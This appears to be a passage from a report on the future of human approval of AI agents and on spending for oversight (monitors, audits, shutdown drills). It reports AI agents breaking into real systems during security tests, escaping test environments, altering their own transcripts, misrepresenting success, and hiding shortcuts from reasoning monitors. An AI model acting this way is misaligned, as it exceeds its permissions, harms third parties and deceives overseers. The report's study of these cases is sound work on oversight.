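Approval should last longest where work is hard to check and hard to undo, because a company can't easily learn how often the agent is wrong. A poor choice of treatment may not become obvious for years, and even then nobody knows how the patient would have done on a different one. Doctors, lawyers and engineers also have to sign much of this work. But the approver has the same difficulty judging the AI's proposal, so people may keep signing after they have stopped doing any real review. There is perhaps a 30% chance that at the end of 2031 approvers in this kind of work could still catch most errors planted by a tester.

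Programs can do most of the checking for work that is easy to check but hard to undo. However, one human approval costs little compared with a failed payment run, so companies will probably keep human approval for the largest actions and have supervisors watch the rest. Yoon thinks habit is another reason people keep it. Most people make themselves the final check on such work, although software could enforce many of the same limits, for example by restricting the agent's access or doing a trial run first.

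A retailer's product descriptions are hard to judge automatically but easy to correct. An editor who approves each one today could instead set the style, read a sample, and withdraw any that customers complain about. Authors may keep approving every change to their own essays because they want to, but they probably account for a small share of this work.

When a test can confirm the result and one click can reverse it, an approver adds almost nothing. The 25% estimate for 2028 may even be too high, because the formula assumes that approval is the usual design at the end of 2026, which is doubtful for simple tasks such as sorting messages.

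The half-lives are judgments, and the results depend heavily on them. Halving the six-year half-life would lower the 2031 estimate for the hardest work from 65% to about 50%, and doubling it would raise the estimate to about 80%. The formula also spreads the risk smoothly over time, but approval may survive until a particular obstacle disappears and then end within months.

### The case for lasting human control

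In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it, and stepping in when necessary. They compare this to industrialisation, after which many people who would once have done manual labour operated machines instead.

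Although theirs is a leading case for human control, they do not expect people to approve every action. They think this would lose so much of the benefit of automation that reviewers would either approve actions without checking them or see their company lose to a less careful rival. They expect people to supervise systems instead, and would rather rely on audits, on circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit, and on giving each system access only to what it needs.

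Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the estimates above mainly in expecting slower change. They argue that a better model changes little until people build useful products with it and organisations rearrange their work, a process that took decades with electricity. They expect high-stakes work to change especially slowly because failures there are hard to predict. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already noticed.

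Evidence on adoption mostly supports them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

Their predictions about capability look weaker. They expected AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Equal performance is consistent with the prediction, but a little more progress in AI would refute it.

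Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to preserve most human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. This argument is convincing only when the company pays for the errors. They accept that companies often pass the costs of poor safety on to others, and they want regulation to prevent it.

### The case for full automation

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI will only temporarily help people do their jobs, and that agents will eventually replace workers in virtually all work. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents, so they have a commercial interest in this future.

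They argue that full automation can scale further than tools that need a human operator. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They think any country that gives up gains like this will fall far behind, so restrictions can only delay full automation. Countries have abandoned some technologies, such as nuclear power, when alternatives worked about as well. But several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, because nothing else could replace those weapons.

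Nuclear weapons are a poor example for the question of approval, though, because governments built them but kept the decision to use them in human hands. A technology can spread widely while people strictly limit its authority to act, particularly when a mistake would be irreversible.

Barnett and colleagues give no date for full automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, says they believe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can) is relatively far off. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize expects AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but doesn't expect most programming jobs to disappear immediately. People likewise kept writing software long after compilers took over writing machine code.

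Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about 2031 and Mechanize about a later date, but they disagree about whether people will still be useful as controllers once agents can also specify and monitor work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people using AI will remain about as capable as AI alone in most fields, though they concede this is no longer true of chess. Mechanize expects human involvement to become a bottleneck everywhere.

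### Forecasts with dates

Published forecasts range from 2028 to 2116, partly because they predict different things. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when AI will become indispensable for programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The 2116 date comes from an older survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

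| Source | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo) | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms even very good professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
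| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation | 2116 |

The dates for desk jobs assume that the event happens before 2100. Both groups gave that an 80% chance. Only three months earlier, Kokotajlo had forecast late 2029, and the AI Futures Project moved its timelines slightly closer again later in 2026.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not expect all occupations to be fully automatable until 2116. The paper attributes this gap to the time needed for economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues asked when occupations *could* be automated, not when employers would automate them, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

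The experts seem to have underestimated recent progress. In the spring survey, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

None of these forecasts covers who approves the work. An AI company could find agents indispensable and still have an engineer approve each change to its code. Forecasts of adoption point to slower change than forecasts of capability do. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Metaculus forecasters expect US employment to be only 0.5% lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 4% lower in 2035. But companies can stop having people approve individual actions without cutting staff, so stable employment would not show that people still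 approved the work.

The estimates in this section are closer to the AI Futures Project on how fast agents will improve, and to Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly hospitals and banks will change their procedures.

AI companies' own research is an early test. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents do most of the work there and that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. People still make decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. This fits the prediction that approval lasts longest where mistakes are hard to find and undo. But the companies expect agents to be developing their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. If that happens and other industries follow quickly, the 65% forecast for 2031 is much too high.

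### What could make the estimates wrong?

A large accident could bring human approval back. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031.

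Governments would probably respond only in the affected field, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. An accident of this size might raise the 2031 estimates for hard-to-undo work in that field by 15 to 20 percentage points. The increase would be smaller if the cause was a cyberattack, because a cyberattack can be over before anyone reads an approval request.

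Companies and governments might also respond by slowing AI development, which would not require anyone to approve an agent's actions. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The US administration has argued that the country can't pause because China won't.

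A sudden gain in reliability would push the estimates down. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

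Here *p* is the agent's success rate on one task. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has a consistency score of 0.64 and the second has a score of 1. A company could give the task the second agent always fails to a clerk and stop checking the other nine, but it would have to check everything the first agent does.

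Greater consistency could therefore end a lot of human approval even if average accuracy stayed the same. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, and progress can be abrupt. METR's figure of 3.1 hours in May was about twice April's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance that AI will outperform all software engineers and match highly competent chief executives by 2030.

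Even then, companies would need time to confirm the improvement. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 3,000 results without an error to show that an agent is wrong less than once in a thousand times. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day could collect them in three days. A hospital that treats 30 patients a year for a rare disease would need a century, unless it shared data with others. A jump in reliability would therefore end human approval of refunds long before it ended human approval of treatments for rare diseases.

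Better automated checking could have an even larger effect, because it moves work from one row of the table to another. Yoon suggests using an AI model as a judge, or replacing a vague goal with a measurable one. For example, an agent could keep rewriting a web page until 3% of visitors buy something. Companies can also make mistakes easier to undo by releasing changes to a few customers first. If automated checking and gradual releases both worked for a task that is now hard to check and hard to undo, its chance of still having human approval in 2031 would fall from 65% to 5%.

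But a measurable goal can be a poor substitute for the real one. A misleading web page might reach 3% more easily than an honest one, and an AI judge may share the agent's blind spots. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests, which look for signs that a model is pursuing unintended goals, failed to distinguish ordinary models from one deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company that relied on a similar test could remove its reviewers because the test found no problems, even though it couldn't detect the important ones.

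## Where should money for oversight go?

A company paying for oversight in 2026 can't know whether people will still be approving its AI system's actions in 2031. So it needs to know how much harm each purchase prevents now, and whether the purchase would still be useful if per-action approval disappeared or became a formality. The table covers both questions for five ways a shop with a refund assistant could spend its oversight money.

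| Use of money | What the shop might buy | Useful if nobody approves single refunds? |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools for approving single actions | A screen that puts the order, the courier's record and the proposed refund side by side | Only for refunds that still go to a clerk |
| Tools for supervising many agents | Random samples, alerts when payouts jump, rules for referring cases to a person | Yes, if somebody has time to respond |
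| Automated monitors | A second AI model that checks each refund | Yes |
| Outside audits and incident reporting | An independent inspection of the records, and news of failures at other companies | Yes |
| Human skill and the power to stop systems | Practice in halting the assistant and handling refunds by hand | Yes |

### What does an overseer need?

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and on interviews with people who build, use and study agents. The laboratory gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then examines the results and the records of how the agents produced them.

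In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly was close to the group average, so the agent's answer passed the test. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked the agent's steps. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

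Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires an overseer to know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, control what it is allowed to do, and be able to step in before a failure becomes serious. In the products they observed, developers concentrated on the ability to step in, partly because an approval prompt is easier to build than a clear account of an agent's work. But that ability is little use to overseers who can't tell when they need to step in.

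Showing the overseer everything doesn't solve the problem. Passi and Singh describe a test in which the five agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, over a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour. The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the agent is probably analysing the wrong data.

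Passi and Singh advise developers to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Developers should also provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and choose what to show according to the task and the user's expertise. Companies that deploy agents should obtain access to the logs and the right to an independent review before they adopt a system. They should give overseers enough time, training and authority, and decide in advance who can halt an agent or revoke its passwords.

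Fieldwork in one laboratory can show how oversight fails but not how often, and Passi and Singh didn't test whether their advice prevents failures. They also say that human oversight will always be necessary, which the fieldwork can't establish. But most of their advice would still apply if people stopped approving each action, because an auditor reading the records a month later needs to connect a result to the steps behind it as much as an approver does.

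### Better tools for approving single actions

Approval tools can make each decision easier or reduce the number of decisions, and the best evidence favours reducing the number. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones. There is much less evidence that a better interface keeps reviewers alert over months of work.

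Approval may be most valuable when a company first introduces an agent. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that a company learns what the agent really does by reading every output at that stage. Once approval becomes routine, Neely recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that never go through automatically, and a second check by a different system. These are an adviser's untested opinions, but they fit the experiments on approval fatigue.

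If agents no longer need approval for each action, the company loses most of what it spent on approval screens. It can still use the short list to decide which cases an otherwise independent agent must refer to a person.

### Tools for supervising many agents

A supervisor with thirty agents can't read everything they do, so the company has to choose what the supervisor sees. Random sampling works well for common problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by claiming to have converted a set of tests when it had deleted one. Serious attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. At a rate of 2%, a random sample of 150 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

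Random sampling works badly for rare problems. If six runs out of 141,000 go seriously wrong, a supervisor who reads a random tenth of all runs has a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reading those 14,100 runs would also take a lot of work, so the supervisor needs alerts that pick out suspicious runs.

Alerts and referrals need rules about who must respond, when, and what they must decide. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) show how software can record such rules for an agent that answers customers' emails. They propose reducing human approval in stages as an agent proves reliable, while keeping the logs, the referral rules and the ability to undo its actions. The email example is an illustration, so it provides no evidence that the method catches more mistakes.

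Teams of agents create another difficulty, because each agent may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks, and the single agents scored 0.241 higher on its measure of safety. The gap fell to 0.039, a reduction of 84%, when the researchers accounted for whether the agents in each run had tested for harm, discovered it and fixed it. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from these three behaviours.

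Naming one agent as safety lead restored much of the checking, while a written safety document seemed instead to make the agents choose more cautiously. Using both was the most reliable remedy. A group chat also restored some of the checking, but group chats and mutual critique didn't help reliably overall. So a company may gain more from making one agent responsible for safety than from paying for several agents to criticise one another. The company still has to decide which person the safety lead reports to.

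Supervision tools keep their value if a company replaces approval of each action with supervision, but not if it removes people altogether, because nobody would be there to read the tools' alerts.

### Can automated monitors do the watching?

An automated monitor is usually an AI model that reviews another agent's actions, written reasoning, or both. It can block an action or alert a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a broader automated investigation, and finally people.

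Reviewing in layers makes it possible to handle very large volumes. In one search of its records, Anthropic started with about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending a minute on each of those would have needed about 77 working years.

Monitors also have the best direct comparison with human approvers of any use of the money. In the Claude Code test, the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Because a monitor doesn't depend on an approver, it remains useful when approval disappears. However, a monitor that works on one model may not work on the next.

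A developer can damage its own monitors by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model had become much more honest than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

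Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a related mistake, in which some of the company's training runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Money spent preventing such accidents therefore protects the monitors that the company has already paid for.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers avoid this mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,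 2026).

Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. Some translate that activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in its live systems. But according to Lindsey, they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company can reasonably add these monitors to its other checks, but shouldn't dismiss its supervisors because of them.

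### Which oversight could have caught Claude's break-ins?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

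Human approval of each action would probably have been a weak safeguard. The runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and at least one had more than 1,800 actions. Approving those at nine seconds each would have taken four and a half hours. The approver would also have expected attacks, since attacking was the task, and would have shared the mistaken belief that the targets were simulated.

But Mythos 5 also looked for ways to pay for a phone number so it could open an email account. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a human participant would probably have realized from steps like these that this was no longer just an exercise. A rule that referred any attempt to spend money or open an outside account to a human reviewer might therefore have stopped the run with a single question.

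Anthropic later tested existing monitors on the records of three of the incidents.

| Model | Actions that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked | Would a monitor reading the records have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

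The monitor reading the records failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written claims that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But removing the reasoning would have been a mistake with the internal research model, whose actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise. It is probably safest to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, which costs more but covers both kinds of failure.

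Auto mode prompts the user after it blocks three actions in a row. If blocks occurred independently, any three actions would trigger a prompt about 29% of the time for Mythos 5, but only 0.03% of the time for the internal research model. These figures are rough because blocks come in clusters. Still, a supervisor would almost certainly have been prompted about Mythos 5 quickly, and might never have been prompted about the internal model. In an unattended test, nobody would have been there to respond.

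Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment and that alert a person, and found that they reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. Because it built them in response to those incidents, the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new. Other classifiers, which Anthropic uses to stop customers carrying out cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents, but it leaves them off during security tests because they also flag so much legitimate testing.

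The cheapest safeguards would have come before the runs started. Anthropic and its testing partner could have checked that the machines were offline, told the models which systems they could attack, and given them a working way to abandon a task. The early Opus 4.6 model tried to stop eight times, and an alert on the first attempt would have given a supervisor good reason to look.

### Outside audits and incident reporting

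Incident reporting uncovered the break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later and found three incidents the day after that, at least one of them from April. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside audit by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained another incident, involving Opus 4.6, which had gone undetected since January. In July, Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A first incident report can therefore be very useful as a warning even if it is wrong about the cause.

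Audits can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use alone while investigating the Hugging Face breach, or around $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. METR relied on AI to read most of them, which left it unsure whether its own tools were reporting accurately.

The records can also be unreliable. The OpenAI agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. Before paying for an audit, a company should therefore store its logs where its agents can't change them.

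Outside evaluators can also test the monitors themselves. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside an AI developer to check, among other things, whether its monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect a serious incident, and whether anyone has good reason to trust them. OpenAI has announced a first pilot of this approach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several organisations, who would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents.

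A shop can't spend $400,000 on an investigation, but it could pay someone to inspect a few hundred refunds, and it could ask its supplier for prompt notice of failures elsewhere. Both would be useful whether or not a clerk approved each refund. The shop would still learn of problems late, however, so these measures would do much more to prevent a repeat than the original harm.

### Keeping the skill and power to stop a system

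A warning prevents harm only if someone can act on it. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach. A day is plenty of time to shut down agents if the person on duty knows how and doesn't need permission from a manager who can't be reached.

A company that has the power to stop work also has to be willing to lose time and money by doing so. After the break-ins, Anthropic halted its security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs of cheating. Few companies will do this unless they have decided beforehand who can order a halt and what would justify one.

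People also have to investigate warnings properly. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Buying a more sensitive monitor would not have solved this, because the existing monitors had already flagged the tasks.

A shop could practise shutting down its refund assistant one quiet morning each month, timing the shutdown and having clerks handle the waiting claims by hand, much as pilots practise handling simulated failures. No experiment has compared companies that hold such drills for AI agents with companies that don't, so the case for them rests mainly on evidence from other industries and on recent incidents.

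Staff who can do the work themselves are useful whether or not a company keeps human approval, but they matter more if it removes that step, because no one else can catch a fault before it reaches the customer. A company can install a monitor in weeks, but may need months to find and train replacements for these staff.

### Dividing a budget across three futures

Suppose an online retailer's refund agent causes two kinds of harm each year. Scattered mistakes cost £400,000. A hidden fault, such as a kind of fraud that the agent always misses, costs £10,000 a day until somebody notices it and halts the agent. With no further spending, it takes 40 days to notice the fault and another 10 to halt the agent, so the fault costs £500,000.

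Each of the five uses costs £50,000 a year. The retailer doesn't know whether it will end up removing people, keeping their approval in name only, or having them supervise many agents. The effects below are invented to illustrate the choice.

- Approval tools help clerks catch another 25% of the scattered mistakes in the refunds they approve. This is worth £100,000 under nominal approval. It is worth £10,000 under supervision, where clerks approve only the refunds responsible for a tenth of the harm, and nothing after removal.
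- Supervision tools let full-time supervisors notice the fault 20 days sooner, which is worth £200,000. Clerks busy with approvals notice it only two days sooner, and after removal nobody is watching.
- Automated monitors block 20% of scattered mistakes and reveal the fault five days sooner, for a total of £130,000 in every future.
- Audits and incident reports reveal the fault ten days sooner, or six days sooner if supervisors would have found it fairly quickly anyway.
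- Practice in stopping the agent cuts the time needed to halt it from ten days to two, which is worth £80,000 in every future.

The table shows what the retailer gains or loses after paying the £50,000.

| Use of £50,000 | Removal | Nominal approval | Lasting supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tools | −£50,000 | +£50,000 | −£40,000 |
| Supervision tools | −£50,000 | −£30,000 | +£150,000 |
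| Automated monitors | +£80,000 | +£80,000 | +£80,000 |
| Audits and incident reports | +£50,000 | +£50,000 | +£10,000 |
| Skill and power to stop | +£30,000 | +£30,000 | +£30,000 |

A cautious retailer with £150,000 should spend it on monitors, audits and the ability to stop the agent, because these pay for themselves in all three futures, while approval tools and supervision tools each do so in only one.

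How the retailer should spend another £50,000 depends on which outcome it expects. Supervision tools are worth buying if the chance of lasting supervision is above 25%, even ignoring their small benefit under nominal approval. Approval tools are worth buying only if the chance of nominal approval is at least 44%. Supervision is the more likely outcome for refunds, so supervision tools are the better purchase. A hospital using AI to choose treatments might reasonably choose approval tools instead, because nominal approval is the most likely outcome for work that is hard to check and hard to undo.

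These results depend heavily on the hidden fault. If the agent made only scattered mistakes, monitors would still gain £30,000, but supervision tools, audits and practice in stopping the agent would lose money. But repeated faults are a serious risk with AI because every copy of an agent can make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did at closed freeway lanes.

The table also treats the purchases as independent, but some depend on others. A monitor that sends alerts is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on them. A company that can afford only a little of each should therefore fund one dependable alert and one person who can halt the agent before paying for wider coverage.

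### Will better monitors speed up the removal of people?

Someone who wants people to stay in control might object that funding monitors will help to remove those people. A good monitor makes the human approver look unnecessary, and its records give the company evidence for dropping the approval step, as has already happened with Claude Code.

Whether replacing a human approver with a monitor makes the system less safe depends on how well the person was doing. Suppose an approver catches half of the agent's serious errors, and the company adds a monitor that catches 60% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the two together catch 80%. If the company then dismisses the approver, the share falls to 60%, which is still more than the approver caught alone. But if the monitor catches only 40%, dismissing the approver leaves the company catching fewer errors than it did before it bought the monitor.

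The objection is therefore strongest where human approvers are good at their work, as some doctors and engineers are, and weakest where approval is already a formality. Some companies would remove human approvers even without a good monitor to replace them. Many Claude Code users had turned off approval prompts before the automated check existed, so for them the realistic alternative to a monitor was no check.

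A company can reduce the risk by testing the monitor and the approver on the same planted errors before it removes anyone. It should also compare which errors each one misses, since a monitor that catches more errors may still miss the most expensive ones. The company saves wages if the monitor does better, so an outside auditor should run the comparison or at least check it.

### Does neglecting approval tools guarantee that approval fails?

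A company that expects human approval to become a formality may refuse to spend money on it. Its clerks then keep their poor screens and impossible workloads and miss most errors, so approval does become a formality. The failure would look like proof that people can't oversee AI, even though the company hadn't given its clerks the means to do it.

Passi and Singh found that developers added prompts and stop buttons without giving users the knowledge to use them well. This supports the objection, because the poor record of human approval may partly reflect poor design. Claude Code users also readily reject plans, which shows that people don't approve everything automatically.

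But better design can't remove the limits on time and attention. A clearer screen won't turn a clerk with nine seconds per refund into a careful reviewer, and giving the clerk two minutes would make each approval more than 13 times as expensive. The objection justifies spending on approval where decisions are few and each matters a great deal, but not where people must approve every small action.

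Approval tools are also a safer investment if they would still be useful after the approvals stopped. A feature that links each proposed refund to the evidence behind it would later help a supervisor reading samples or an auditor investigating a complaint, whereas a faster "approve" button would not.

The company can test the rest on a small scale before deciding. In the retailer's case, better approval tools pay for themselves under nominal approval if they raise the share of mistakes caught by at least 12.5 percentage points. The company could usually detect an improvement of that size by planting a few hundred errors and dividing them between clerks with the new tools and clerks with the old ones.
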